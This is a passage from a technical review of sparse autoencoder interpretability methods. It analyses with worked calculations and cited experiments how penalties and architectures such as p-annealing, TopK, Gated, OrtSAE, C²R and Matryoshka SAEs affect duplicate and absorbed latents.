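Latents with very similar directions can have different meanings. Bussmann and Leask found that one weekday latent in their smallest SAE became separate latents for individual days in an SAE with 49,152 latents. Suppose the Monday and Tuesday latents have a cosine of 0.9 because both contain the same weekday signal, and the rest of each is specific to its day. A merged latent that writes only the weekday signal keeps 90% of each latent's squared strength but can't distinguish Monday from Tuesday. The right grouping therefore depends on the question, because the merged latent is fine for detecting weekdays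 but useless for studying how the model works out which day comes next.

A reader of the stitching post suggested checking whether the narrower latents fire together. If they rarely fire together, they may be alternatives within a broader concept, like the days of the week. If they often fire in mixtures, they may describe a shared space, as red, green and blue do for colour. Adding their activations would then discard the proportions, which carry the meaning. This test is useful, but it can't distinguish alternatives from duplicates that alternate, because latents of either kind rarely fire together. Distinguishing them requires comparing how the latents affect the model's output.

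*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) groups latents by the words they fire on. It represents each latent by a weighted average of word embeddings, which are vectors that place similar words close together, and then clusters these averages. This can group latents that never fire together. It could also group latents that respond to the same words for different reasons, such as spelling and meaning.

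A latent that combines concepts needs to belong to several groups at once. For example, a latent for French legal text belongs with both French and law. The canonical-units paper handles this by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE represents each direction as a sum of about four of its 2,304 components. For a latent about Albert Einstein, the components included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given explanations of a latent's components, a language model picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time.

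The meta-SAE result is good evidence that many latents are combinations, but the components explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so replacing the latents with them would lose much of what the latents write. The meta-SAE would also give exact duplicates the same description, but the paper doesn't report how many there were.

Grouping by direction works worst for absorption. A search for similar decoders would miss the latent that fires on "short", because its decoder barely points along the "starts with S" direction. Researchers can find such a latent if they already know to look for words beginning with S, but not if they are relying on the SAE to learn that the model represents first letters.

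## Penalties with a power below one

A p-penalty with p below one penalizes co-active duplicates more than a single latent, which L1 doesn't do. The researchers who reported that L1 SAEs learn too many features proposed this change as the remedy. By the earlier formula, the penalty on n equal shares is n^(1 − p) times the penalty on one latent, so the penalty on two copies is 41% higher at p = ½ and 74% higher at p = 0.2, regardless of signal strength.

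### Why one copy tends to win

An equal split is the most expensive way for two latents to share a signal, so any imbalance lowers the penalty. For a signal of strength 1 and p = ½:

| Shares | Penalty | Slope for the stronger latent | Slope for the weaker latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.414 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.407 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.265 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
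| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.095 | 0.50 | 5.00 |

With a power below one, the penalty rises more steeply at small activations, so gradient descent pushes the weaker of the two latents down harder. The reconstruction error pushes both up equally because they have the same direction. Activation therefore moves from the weaker copy to the stronger one until only one is left. Two exactly equal latents would stay equal, but random starting weights make exact equality very unlikely.

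If the two directions differ slightly, one latent can still be better. Take a signal of strength 1 halfway between two directions with a cosine of 0.9, and let λ = 0.2. With the best activations in each case, the total loss is:

| Penalty | One latent | Two latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 0.235 | 0.195 |
| p = ½ | 0.245 | 0.281 |

Unlike L1, which favours keeping both latents, p = ½ favours keeping one, but gradient descent may not remove the other. At a cosine of 0.9, moving a little activation from one latent to the other turns the reconstruction away from the signal, and the added error outweighs the reduction in the penalty. The equal split becomes unstable only when the cosine exceeds about 0.92. The pair may well reach that point, because shrinkage turns both decoder directions towards the signal, as it does under L1.

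Alternating duplicates incur the same penalty as a single latent, whatever the value of p. A p-penalty could even turn co-active duplicates into alternating ones. If one French latent has the larger share on legal passages and the other on recipes, the penalty widens both gaps. If the encoders can tell the two topics apart, each latent may end up active on only one of them, and the dictionary would still have two latents for French.

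### What happens to a single latent

A power below one also changes how an SAE treats a signal that only one latent carries. At p = ½, the loss for a signal of strength s is (s − f)² + λ√f. Apart from f = 0, its minimum satisfies

f = s − λ/(4√f)

The missing amount, λ/(4√f), gets smaller as the activation grows. Under L1 it is always λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best activations are:

| Signal | L1 | p = ½ | L0 |
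| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.90 | 3.97 | 4 |

The L1 column follows the familiar λ/2 rule, which *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves for perpendicular directions, so L1 drops signals below 0.10. At p = ½ the cut-off is higher. The nonzero minimum beats f = 0 only if the signal exceeds

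(3/2)(λ/2)^(2/3)

which is about 0.32 here. At that point the best activation jumps from zero to 0.22.

The same λ doesn't have the same strength under both penalties, so it is fairer to compare them at the same cut-off. L1 needs a λ of about 0.65 to remove everything below 0.32, and it then reduces a signal of 1 to an activation of only 0.68. The p-penalty removes the same weak signals but gives the signal of 1 an activation of 0.95. This smaller reduction of strong signals is the best argument for the p-penalty, and it is unrelated to duplicates.

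A standard SAE can't fully exploit this advantage because its encoder uses a ReLU, whose output rises smoothly from zero and can't jump. *AbsTopK* (2025) derives ReLU from the L1 penalty, and both JumpReLU and TopK from L0. The ideal rule for p = ½ jumps at a threshold, as JumpReLU does, but also shrinks the signal slightly. A ReLU that turns on at a signal of 0.32 and outputs 0.95 for a signal of 1 will output 5.2 for a signal of 4, while the ideal output is 3.97. The mismatch is small only for features whose strength hardly varies.

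### Trouble near zero

The slope of √f is 0.5 at an activation of 1, 5 at 0.01 and 50 at 0.0001, and grows without limit as the activation approaches zero. One of the researchers who favoured p below one saw instability in toy models, and a colleague traced it to this slope. The colleague worried that a latent with small accidental overlaps might die altogether, when training should have removed only the overlaps.

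A French latent might fire at strength 4 on the 2% of inputs that are French, and at 0.0001 on another 10% because its encoder is slightly off. The penalty on all these inputs pushes down the latent's single offset. Under L1, the accidental activations together push five times as hard as the French ones, because they are five times as common. At p = ½ they push 1,000 times as hard. This push ends when the accidental activations reach zero, so an established latent should keep firing on French. A latent that has only begun to learn French, and whose activations are all weak, could stop firing on every input and stay dead.

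The result also depends on the starting point, because zero is a local minimum however strong the signal is. With λ = 0.2 and a signal of 1, a latent that starts at 0.003 grows towards 0.95. One that starts at 0.002 goes to zero, because the penalty pushes it down with a slope of 2.24 and the reconstruction error pulls it up with a slope of only 2.00. Under L1 the downward slope would be 0.2, and the latent would grow from any positive activation. If two latents are duplicates, the one with the larger starting activation may therefore drive the other to zero, even if the other has the better direction.

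### The square-root penalty on a language model

In 2024, two researchers trained SAEs with the p = ½ penalty on the residual stream of Pythia-70M. They had noticed that a latent's strong activations usually make sense but its weak ones often don't. For example, one latent fired strongly on apostrophes and weakly on many unrelated tokens. A penalty that targets weak activations seemed a natural fix.

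At most sparsity levels, the square-root SAEs reconstructed the activations better than L1 SAEs with the same L0, but they did worse at an L0 of around 15. Most of the improvement came from less shrinkage. The reconstructions were closer to the right length, and the median activation rose from 0.28 to 0.43. The directions of the reconstructions improved too.

The square-root penalty also produced more latents that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. Taking the square root twice, which gives p = ¼, worked worse than taking it once. One would expect both results if the steep slope near zero were silencing latents, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

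Using √(0.1f) instead of √f has the same effect as lowering λ, because √(0.1f) is about 0.32√f. The experimenters suggested it so that the heavy pressure would apply only to very small activations, but a power penalty has no built-in scale that separates weak activations from strong ones.

### Lowering p during training

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) lower p gradually, because in their first experiments starting with a low p tended to leave training stuck in poor local minima. Their method, p-annealing, uses plain L1 for the first 10,000 steps, a little over a quarter of the run, and then lowers p linearly to 0.2.

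Changing p changes the size of the penalty. An activation of 0.1 counts as 0.1 at p = 1 but as 0.63 at p = 0.2. After each change in p, the method therefore rescales λ to keep the total penalty on recent batches the same. The penalty's slope still falls as p decreases. If all active latents have the same activation, holding the total fixed makes the slope proportional to p, so shrinkage at p = 0.2 is about a fifth of what it was under L1.

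Starting with L1 and then lowering p below one seems sensible for handling duplicates. During the L1 phase, latents can find their directions without the steep penalty slope near zero, and co-active copies can share a signal without increasing the penalty. Once p falls below one, the sharing becomes unstable and one copy should start to take over the signal.

Karvonen and colleagues tested p-annealing on two small language models, one trained on transcripts of chess games and the other on transcripts of Othello games. Board positions have known properties, such as a knight on f3, that latents might detect. To compute coverage, their main score, the researchers find the latent that best detects each property and average the F1 scores of these latents. F1 combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the property's occurrences that the latent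 detects).

SAEs with p-annealing had better coverage than SAEs with constant L1. They roughly matched Gated SAEs, which have a separate part of the encoder that determines whether each latent fires and need 50% more computation per pass. The two methods also reduced shrinkage by similar amounts. In some of the chess comparisons, though, Gated SAEs preserved more of the language model's performance.

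Coverage can't reveal co-active duplicates, because it uses only the best latent for each property. It does fall when duplicates alternate, since a latent that fires in half of the cases and has no false positives has an F1 of 0.67. A second score, board reconstruction, wouldn't reveal alternating duplicates, because it marks a property as present if any latent with at least 95% precision for it fires. Two alternating duplicates would together score as well as one latent that fires in every case.

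The best chess SAE scores were 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this gap to latents for whole configurations, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. A lower p doesn't discourage such combination latents. Alternating duplicates could also produce a gap like this.

### Combining p-annealing with aligned training

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) addresses dead latents, one of the side effects of p-annealing, by forcing the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1. In a standard SAE the two directions can diverge, and many latents end up with a dot product near zero. Brzozowski and Chung found that such latents tend to be harder to interpret and less likely to reappear in another SAE.

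They combined the constraint with p-annealing in SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M. About 73% of latents stayed alive with p-annealing alone, and nearly all did when the constraint was added. The SAEs with the constraint also explained more of the variance at most sparsity levels. At the highest sparsity levels, p-annealing alone preserved the language model's predictions slightly better.

Counting dead latents doesn't show why the 27% died. Some might have been copies of a stronger latent, in which case the penalty worked, but others might have been useful latents that its steep slope pushed to zero.

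The constraint itself should make co-active duplicates difficult. Suppose two latents have the same unit decoder direction. Each encoder must have a dot product of 1 with that direction, so with offsets of zero, a signal of 4 along it gives both latents an activation of 4, and the SAE reconstructs the signal as 8. Offsets of -2 would correct this only for signals of exactly 4. A signal of 6, for example, would be reconstructed as 8. Two copies therefore can't share a signal whose strength varies. In a standard SAE they can, by halving their encoders. The copies can still activate on different inputs, because the constraint leaves the rest of each encoder free to respond to topic. Brzozowski and Chung did not test either prediction. They compared decoder directions between training runs of SAEs without p-annealing.

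### Combined latents get a larger discount

Compared with the L1 penalty, a p-penalty with p below one depends more on how many latents are active and less on how strongly they activate, so merging two features into one latent reduces it by a larger fraction. In the earlier example of French legal text, using one combined latent lowers the L1 penalty by 29%, from 2 to 1.41. At p = ½ it lowers the penalty by 41%, from 2 to 1.19, and the reduction approaches 50% as p falls towards zero.

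Absorption follows the same logic. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, prove that both L1 and TopK favour absorption over separate latents when the reconstruction is equally good. A p-penalty lies between L1 and a count, and the earlier example of a parent feature and its child shows how it behaves. As before, δ is the degree of absorption, and both features have strength 1:

| δ | L1 | p = ½ | L0 |
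| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 2 |
| 0.78 | 1.49 | 1.60 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1 |

At p = ½, the pull towards absorption starts half as strong as under L1, but it grows without limit as the parent latent's activation approaches zero. Under L1, the pull weakens as absorption proceeds. In Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment, the L1 SAE stopped at δ = 0.78, and its parent latent still fired at 0.22. A p-penalty would be more likely to stop that latent from firing completely.

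Tests on a language model don't show the expected increase. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, with up to 65,000 latents. SAEs with p-annealing had less absorption than L1 SAEs and consistently less than Gated SAEs. However, they reconstructed less well, and below 100 active latents, only the L1 SAEs preserved less of the model's performance than they did.

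The calculation and the test may be compatible, because the 41% is a share of the penalty and does not measure its size. Setting λ so that both penalties drop signals below 0.32 gives λ = 0.65 for L1 and 0.2 for p = ½. Combining the two features then lowers the loss by 0.38 under L1 and by 0.16 at p = ½. When both penalties have the same cut-off, L1 gives the stronger incentive to combine features, for every feature strong enough to pass the cut-off. Lowering p therefore increases absorption if λ stays the same, but may reduce it if λ falls enough to keep the sparsity similar.

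### Other penalties that level off

Several other penalties also rise more slowly as an activation grows. Any penalty with this shape that is zero at zero makes an equal split more expensive than a single latent. The alternatives differ mainly in how they treat very weak activations:

| Penalty | One latent at 1 | Two latents at ½ | Increase | Slope at zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1: f | 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
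| p = ½: √f | 1 | 1.41 | 41% | Unlimited |
| Logarithmic: log(1 + f) | 0.69 | 0.81 | 17% | 1 |
| Tanh: tanh(4f) | 1.00 | 1.93 | 93% | 4 |
| Smoothed L0: f/(f + 0.2) | 0.83 | 1.43 | 71% | 5 |

The last three penalties avoid the unlimited slope but hardly discourage duplicates of a weak signal. For a signal of 0.1, the tanh penalty is only 4% higher for two latents than for one, whereas the square-root penalty is 41% higher.

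The logarithmic penalty has had little testing. A commenter on the original proposal found that a penalty built from products of (1 + f) did slightly better than the tanh and p = ½ penalties on a toy problem, but ran the comparison only once.

In February 2024, Anthropic reported that a tanh penalty gave a better trade-off between L0 and the language model's performance than L1 did, often by a wide margin. But the latents were much harder to interpret. Many fired very often, a few on more than 10% of inputs, and changing the penalty's settings didn't fix this. The team suspected that L1 might be useful precisely because it penalises strong activations. That explanation didn't fit well, because a stronger tanh penalty should then have removed the frequent latents, and it didn't. The team set the method aside.

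Four months later, after testing TopK and Gated SAEs, which also reduce shrinkage, Anthropic concluded that the tanh penalty might have been less harmful than it had thought. At an L0 of about 37, a Gated SAE had 4,998 latents that fired on more than one input in 1,000, compared with 360 in an L1 SAE. In a blind rating of 100 latents, the team found no clear difference in quality between the designs. Frequent latents were mostly uninterpretable only when many latents were active at once.

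By January 2025, Anthropic was recommending tanh again, together with JumpReLU. The new recipe raises the penalty's coefficient from zero over the whole run, which makes early training easier, as p-annealing does. It also adds a very small penalty on latents that don't fire, which pulls them back towards their thresholds, so far fewer of them die. These additions address the dangers of a penalty that levels off, but they also make it hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from tanh itself.

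An experiment with the smoothed L0 penalty on GPT-2 small comes closer to separating the two effects. The experimenter added a term that discouraged latents from firing on fewer than one token in 100,000. One resulting SAE had a 6% lower L0 and a 30% lower squared error than an existing L1 SAE. Without the added term, half or more of the latents died and the error was several times higher. With the added term and an ordinary L1 penalty, the SAE had a similar error to the new SAEs but about twice the L0. So the added term kept latents alive, and the smoothed penalty seems to have made the code sparser.

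### Weights that depend on average activation

The adaptive L1 weights of Chaudhry and colleagues work much like the slope of √f, but they depend on a latent's average activation rather than its activation on a single input.

That difference matters for alternating duplicates. If two French latents alternate, each has half the average activation of a single latent. Under the formula Chaudhry and colleagues used for Llama, each copy's weight would be about 41% higher, so the penalty on French text would be about 41% higher with two alternating copies than with one latent. Unlike the p-penalty, this formula can give a single latent a lower penalty than an alternating pair.

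The penalty can also remove true features. A latent that is rarely active early in training gets a heavy weight, becomes even less active and may never recover, so the method starts with uniform weights. Chaudhry and colleagues also tested data in which the true features had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. On these data, training with adaptive L1 weights but without the squared penalty often collapsed to useless solutions. Similar latents can represent distinct features, and a method that makes them compete has to allow for this.

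### Counts of good classifiers on OthelloGPT

Quaisley's *Research Report* compares several sparsity methods on OthelloGPT, a language model trained on Othello games. It counts how many of 180 board properties, such as an enemy piece on a given square, at least one latent detects well. A latent detects a property well if its AUROC is above 0.9, meaning it is more active on a random positive example than on a random negative one more than 90% of the time, with ties counting as half.

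| Method | Good classifiers |
| --- | --- |
| No sparsity penalty | 1 |
| L1 | 29 |
| Smoothed L0 | 38 |
| "Freshman's dream" penalty | 21 |
| Penalty on everything outside the k largest activations | 28 |
| TopK | 34 |
| Leaky TopK | 45 |
| Activation rule that chooses k for each input | 43 |

The "freshman's dream" penalty equals k when k latents fire equally, so splitting a signal evenly between two copies of a latent doubles the penalty. It penalizes co-active duplicates as strongly as L0 does, but SAEs trained with it had the fewest good classifiers of any sparsity method. Leaky TopK limits activations outside the k largest to a small value instead of setting them to zero. Its SAEs had the most good classifiers and no dead latents.

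These differences are only suggestive. Quaisley chose settings partly by guesswork, reports the best SAE for each method and regards the results as leads for further study. Another researcher's earlier run of the L1 method found 33 good classifiers, nearly as many as TopK. The SAEs also differed greatly in sparsity. In the best smoothed-L0 SAE, almost a third of the latents had activations above 1 on an average input, so its advantage over L1 didn't come from a very sparse code.

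The count is also a poor measure of duplication. A property can still have a good classifier even if a copy of that classifier fires alongside it. If two otherwise perfect copies split the property's examples evenly between them, each has an AUROC of only 0.75 and neither counts.

### Has anyone counted the duplicates?

None of these experiments counted near-duplicate latents within a dictionary, so the main prediction for p below one remains untested. The closest measurements compare latents between different SAEs. In the GPT-2 experiment, roughly a tenth of the latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a latent in the L1 SAE, but this doesn't measure duplication within either SAE.

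To test this directly, researchers could train SAEs at several values of p with the same L0 and the same number of live latents, then count the latent pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.9 and record how often each pair fires together. If the calculations are right, pairs that fire together should become rarer as p falls below one. Pairs that fire separately should remain as common, or become more common if some pairs that fired together now alternate.

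## Remedies that change the activation rule, the dictionary or the training data

Lowering the power p changes how the penalty treats the size of an activation. Other remedies limit how many latents fire, act on similar latents directly, or change the dictionary or the data. Researchers designed these mostly to reduce shrinkage, absorption or differences between training runs, so we usually have to work out their effect on duplicates from the formulas.

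### Limiting how many latents fire

In a TopK SAE, a duplicate latent can take a place that another latent could have used. Suppose a passage has a French signal of 4 and a legal signal of 1, and k is 2. If two French latents fire at 2 each, they fill both places and the SAE leaves out the legal signal, for a squared error of 1. If a single French latent fires at 4, the legal latent can fire too, and the error is zero. With k = 3, both French latents and the legal latent fit, so the duplicates don't increase the loss. TopK therefore discourages co-active duplicates only when k is too small to fit them alongside the other signals. Even then, training may be slow to remove them, because a latent outside the top k gets no gradient from that input.

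Alternating duplicates use only one of the k active slots at a time, as a single latent would, so TopK does not prevent them. Gao and colleagues mention an extreme case in which an SAE with k = 1 and unlimited latents could reconstruct every input perfectly by packing the whole space with directions, but would reveal no structure.

TopK also does not penalise activation size, which removes shrinkage. When Gao and colleagues kept the active latents of trained SAEs fixed and re-optimised their activations, the values tended to rise in L1 SAEs but not in TopK ones. But without a size penalty, several latents can carry one signal at large activations while their other components cancel. Adding an L1 term to TopK prevents this.

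Gated SAEs treat co-active duplicates exactly as L1 does. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder into two parts. A gate with score πᵢ determines whether latent i fires. The other part shares the gate's direction but has its own scale and offset, and sets the latent's strength. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(πᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

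where x̂_gate is a reconstruction from the gate scores alone, which makes the gates learn to detect useful signals. The L1 penalty now applies to the gate scores and not to the strengths. This largely cured shrinkage, and the SAEs needed about half as many active latents for a similar reconstruction. But if two latents have the same direction, the loss depends only on the sum of their gate scores and the sum of their strengths. Two French latents at 2 give the same loss as one at 4.

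A gated encoder with shared directions computes the same function as a JumpReLU encoder, but a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 penalty does discourage two latents from representing the same feature. If two latents fire for French, they add 2λ to the loss instead of the λ that one would add, however strong the signal. Training may still miss the better, one-latent solution, because the artificial gradient acts only near each latent's threshold. If both latents have a threshold of 0.5 and fire at 2, the penalty doesn't push either one down.

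The closest thing to a test of these predictions is in *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025), which compares L1 with BatchTopK at the same width (65,536 latents) and the same L0 (70). The paper measures the cosine between each latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour's. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the average was 0.55 for L1 and 0.35 for BatchTopK. On Llama-3-8B, it was 0.52 for L1 and 0.33 for BatchTopK.

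This is good evidence that L1 dictionaries can contain more similar latents, but it doesn't show that L1 makes latents share a signal. The L1 SAEs also had more absorption (0.37 against 0.22 on Gemma), which can produce similar latents that fire on different inputs. They were the only SAEs trained without the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents, and dead latents can lie close together. The team also used AdamW, which normally applies weight decay, and that would favour sharing when the L1 penalty is the same either way.

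Minder and colleagues found near-identical pairs of latents in their L1 crosscoder but none in their BatchTopK crosscoder. Most of the pairs fired in different contexts, so a limit on active latents doesn't explain the difference.

### Pushing similar directions apart

Korznikov and colleagues' own remedy, OrtSAE, is a BatchTopK SAE trained with an added penalty on similar decoder directions. Each training step randomly splits the latents into eight groups and finds each latent's highest cosine similarity with another latent in its group. It then squares these values, averages them and adds 0.25 times the average to the loss. Grouping avoids comparing all 2.1 billion pairs at every step, while any given pair still lands in the same group about once in eight steps.

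The penalty depends only on decoder directions, so it is the same for both kinds of duplicate. The consequences differ, though. Suppose it pushes two French latents apart until their cosine is 0.1:

- **Co-active duplicates** can both fire at 2.7. Their sideways parts cancel, and together they still write a French signal of 4. The pair would now pass a test for similar directions, although two latents still carry one signal.
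- **Alternating duplicates** can't cancel each other's sideways parts. If the two directions lie equally far from French, each latent misses at least 45% of the squared signal on its own passages. The reconstruction error then favours one latent for all French text.

The penalty should therefore work better against alternating duplicates than against co-active ones, which it may only disguise. It also pushes least on the closest copies. For two directions at an angle θ, the push is proportional to sin 2θ. It is greatest at a cosine of 0.71, falls to 28% of that maximum at 0.99, and is zero for identical directions.

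The directions did spread out on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The average nearest-neighbour cosine fell from 0.35 to 0.11, compared with about 0.09 for random directions. Absorption fell from 0.22 to 0.095, while explained variance fell only from 0.843 to 0.836. The abstract also reports 9% more distinct features. This is the share of OrtSAE's latents that had no counterpart with a cosine above 0.2 in a BatchTopK SAE, not a count of duplicates. Only 1.5% of the BatchTopK SAE's latents had no such counterpart in OrtSAE.

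Any such penalty can distort what the SAE learns, because a language model's true features may themselves be similar. If the true directions for Monday and Tuesday have a cosine of 0.9, an SAE can lower the penalty by learning directions that are further apart than the true ones. It could also learn one latent for weekdays in general and others for what is specific to each day. Some researchers would prefer that, but it uses two active latents where one was enough. A low cosine in the trained SAE doesn't show that the learned directions are right, because training favors low cosines regardless of the data.

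Rare features are most at risk because misplacing a rare latent's direction adds little to the average reconstruction error, while the penalty on its similarity to other latents is as large as for a common latent. In a later comparison, Jin and colleagues found that 4.6% of OrtSAE's latents were dead, compared with 0.06% of BatchTopK's. This result is consistent with the concern but doesn't prove it.

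Other penalties define similarity differently. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the sum of the squared inner products of all pairs of directions in a TopK SAE, so it also penalises opposite directions, which aren't duplicates. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) tries to prevent repeated concepts, such as several latents for "dog", by pushing each latent's encoder to be perpendicular to every other latent's decoder. If two latents had the same decoder, each encoder would have to be perpendicular to its own decoder, and the latent couldn't respond to its own signal. The penalty therefore discourages exact duplicates of both kinds.

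A penalty on correlated activations would separate the two kinds. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) uses one in an encoder-only model. In an ordinary SAE, such a penalty would have the same limits as a search for high correlations. It would penalise co-active duplicates but miss alternating ones, and it would also penalise distinct latents that always fire together.

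### Comparing activations across inputs

Jin and colleagues' method, cross-sample consistency regularisation (C²R), combines the similarity of directions with the pattern of firing across a batch. For each latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar decoder direction and computes

ρ² (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

Here zᵢ is the list of latent i's activations on every input in the batch, and ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The factor ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two decoder directions, or zero if the cosine is negative. The loss includes the average of this quantity over all latents, multiplied by a coefficient.

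Suppose a batch contains 100 French passages, each with a signal of 4, and two latents have the French direction:

| Arrangement | ‖zᵢ‖ | ‖zⱼ‖ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One at 4, the other silent | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Co-active, at 2 and 2 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Co-active, at 3 and 1 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Alternating, each at 4 on 50 passages | 28.3 | 28.3 | 56.6 |

The sum of norms is 41% higher for the alternating pair. This follows from the triangle inequality, by which the lengths of two vectors add up to at least the length of their sum, and equal it only if the vectors point the same way. Co-active duplicates with constant shares meet that condition, so the sum of norms, like L1, is the same for them as for a single feature.

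Because of ρ², the full penalty is much lower for a single French latent far from all others than for a co-active pair. ρ² is 1 for two identical directions but only 0.01 for a latent whose nearest neighbour has a cosine of 0.1. But silencing one copy doesn't lower the penalty, because the sum stays at 40, as the first row shows, and ρ² stays at 1 until the directions separate. C²R can therefore reduce co-active duplicates only by pushing their directions apart, and like OrtSAE it may leave two less similar latents that still share the signal.

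For alternating duplicates, a lower sum doesn't necessarily mean a single latent, since the two could also become co-active. Co-activation is hard to learn because a latent gets no gradient on inputs where it is silent. The penalty does put more pressure on the rarer copy. If one latent covers 80 French passages and the other covers 20, the penalty's slope on each activation is 0.11 for the common latent and 0.22 for the rare one.

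Jin and colleagues also prove that the sum of norms discourages absorption only beyond a certain point. In the earlier parent and child example, the sum falls as the degree of absorption δ rises from zero, then grows, so the norms alone encourage slight absorption. The turning point depends on the ratio of the parent's total squared strength on inputs without the child to the child's own total squared strength. The median ratio in their SAE was about 82, which puts the turning point at δ = 0.10. About 88% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked lay beyond the turning point.

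The team compared C²R with three other designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 65,536 latents, k = 100 and five training runs per design. Matryoshka SAEs are nested dictionaries, described below.

| SAE | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption | Latents needed per letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 | 1.10 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 | 1.07 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 | 1.06 |
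| C²R | 0.099 | 0.066 | 1.04 |

The last column gives the average number of latents needed to detect a word's first letter. It comes closest to measuring alternating duplicates, although it also counts ordinary feature splitting. The differences are tiny: over 26 letters, an average of 1.04 means one extra latent in total, and 1.10 means two or three. On Qwen3-8B, all four designs scored the same.

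An ablation supports the calculation above. When the team removed the cosine factor, absorption still fell, to 0.05, but the nearest-neighbour cosine rose to 0.43, higher than for plain BatchTopK. So the cosine factor, not the norms, seems to separate the directions. This version also had much worse reconstruction, though, which confounds the comparison. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar, the same risk as with OrtSAE.

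### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several smaller SAEs. In one version with 4,096 latents, the loss is the sum of four reconstruction errors, computed from the first 128 latents, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all of them. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the input without the other latents, so it tends to learn common, general features. This also protects a general latent from absorption, because the specific latents that would take over its signal are mostly missing from the smaller dictionaries.

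The effect on duplicates depends on their positions in the dictionary. Suppose one French latent is among the first 128 and its copy is not. If both are active at 2 on every French passage, the smallest dictionary outputs 2 instead of 4, for a squared error of 4. If they alternate, it outputs nothing on the half of the passages where only the copy is active, for an average squared error of 8. In both cases, the loss is lower if one early latent carries the whole signal. But if both copies lie between the same two boundaries, every dictionary contains both or neither, and nesting makes no difference. Half of the latents in this version come after the last inner boundary, so duplicates could collect there.

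The measurements in the previous table are consistent with nesting having a partial effect. The nearest-neighbour cosine was a little over half that of BatchTopK, and absorption was the lowest of the four designs. But nesting worsens reconstruction. In Korznikov and colleagues' test on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, explained variance was 0.811 with nesting, compared with 0.843 for BatchTopK. The small dictionaries are also prone to hedging. Counting duplicates separately between each pair of boundaries would be a useful next step.

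### Training several SAEs to agree

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, train several SAEs together and push them to learn similar latents. They reason that a latent found by more than one SAE is more likely to be a true feature. Their method, mutual feature regularisation, matches each latent in one SAE to the direction in another with the highest cosine similarity, and penalises one minus the average of these similarities. It also restarts an SAE if too many of its latents are inactive early in training.

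This penalty does not discourage duplicates. If one SAE has two French latents and the other has one, both copies match it perfectly. The penalty could even create duplicates, because a latent with no counterpart can lower it by becoming a copy of a latent that has one. Paulo and Belrose saw such double matches when comparing SAEs trained without this penalty. When a latent had a closer partner under nearest-neighbour matching than under one-to-one matching, that partner was already matched to another latent. Requiring one-to-one matches would remove the incentive to copy.

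Using the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, as Marks and colleagues do, limits alternating duplicates. Two latents with the same decoder then also have the same encoder, so they can't activate on different topics in French text.

On synthetic data with 512 true features, the method recovered more of them than ordinary training did. The ordinary SAEs also contained a group of about 5 to 15 latents that matched closely between SAEs but resembled no true feature, so agreement between SAEs doesn't guarantee that a latent represents a true feature. On GPT-2 small, the method lowered the reconstruction error by 17.5% at k = 6 but raised it by 8.6% at k = 30. The paper reports a 21% improvement at k = 6 because it divides the reduction by the new error instead of the old one. None of these results measure duplicates within an SAE.

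### Training on damaged inputs

In *Beyond Sparsity*, Pan, Wang and Lei change the training data by applying dropout, which sets randomly chosen parts of the input vector to zero. They then train the SAE to reconstruct the original vector.

Dropout should make alternating duplicates less stable. Two latents that divide French text by topic need encoders that can tell the topics apart. On a damaged input, both may fire and write 8 instead of 4, or neither may fire. A single French latent doesn't need to distinguish topics, and neither do co-active duplicates, so dropout doesn't clearly favor one latent over a co-active pair.

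On Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, dropout made explanations more varied and improved coverage of a reference set of directions. It also raised the effective rank, which measures how evenly the latents spread across the available dimensions. These results suggest less redundancy, but they don't show which kind of duplicate became rarer. The poster gives the example of two latents both explained as "words ending in 'ing'", which could fire together or separately. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) uses masking for the related purpose of reducing absorption.

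### Why a weight penalty removed most latents

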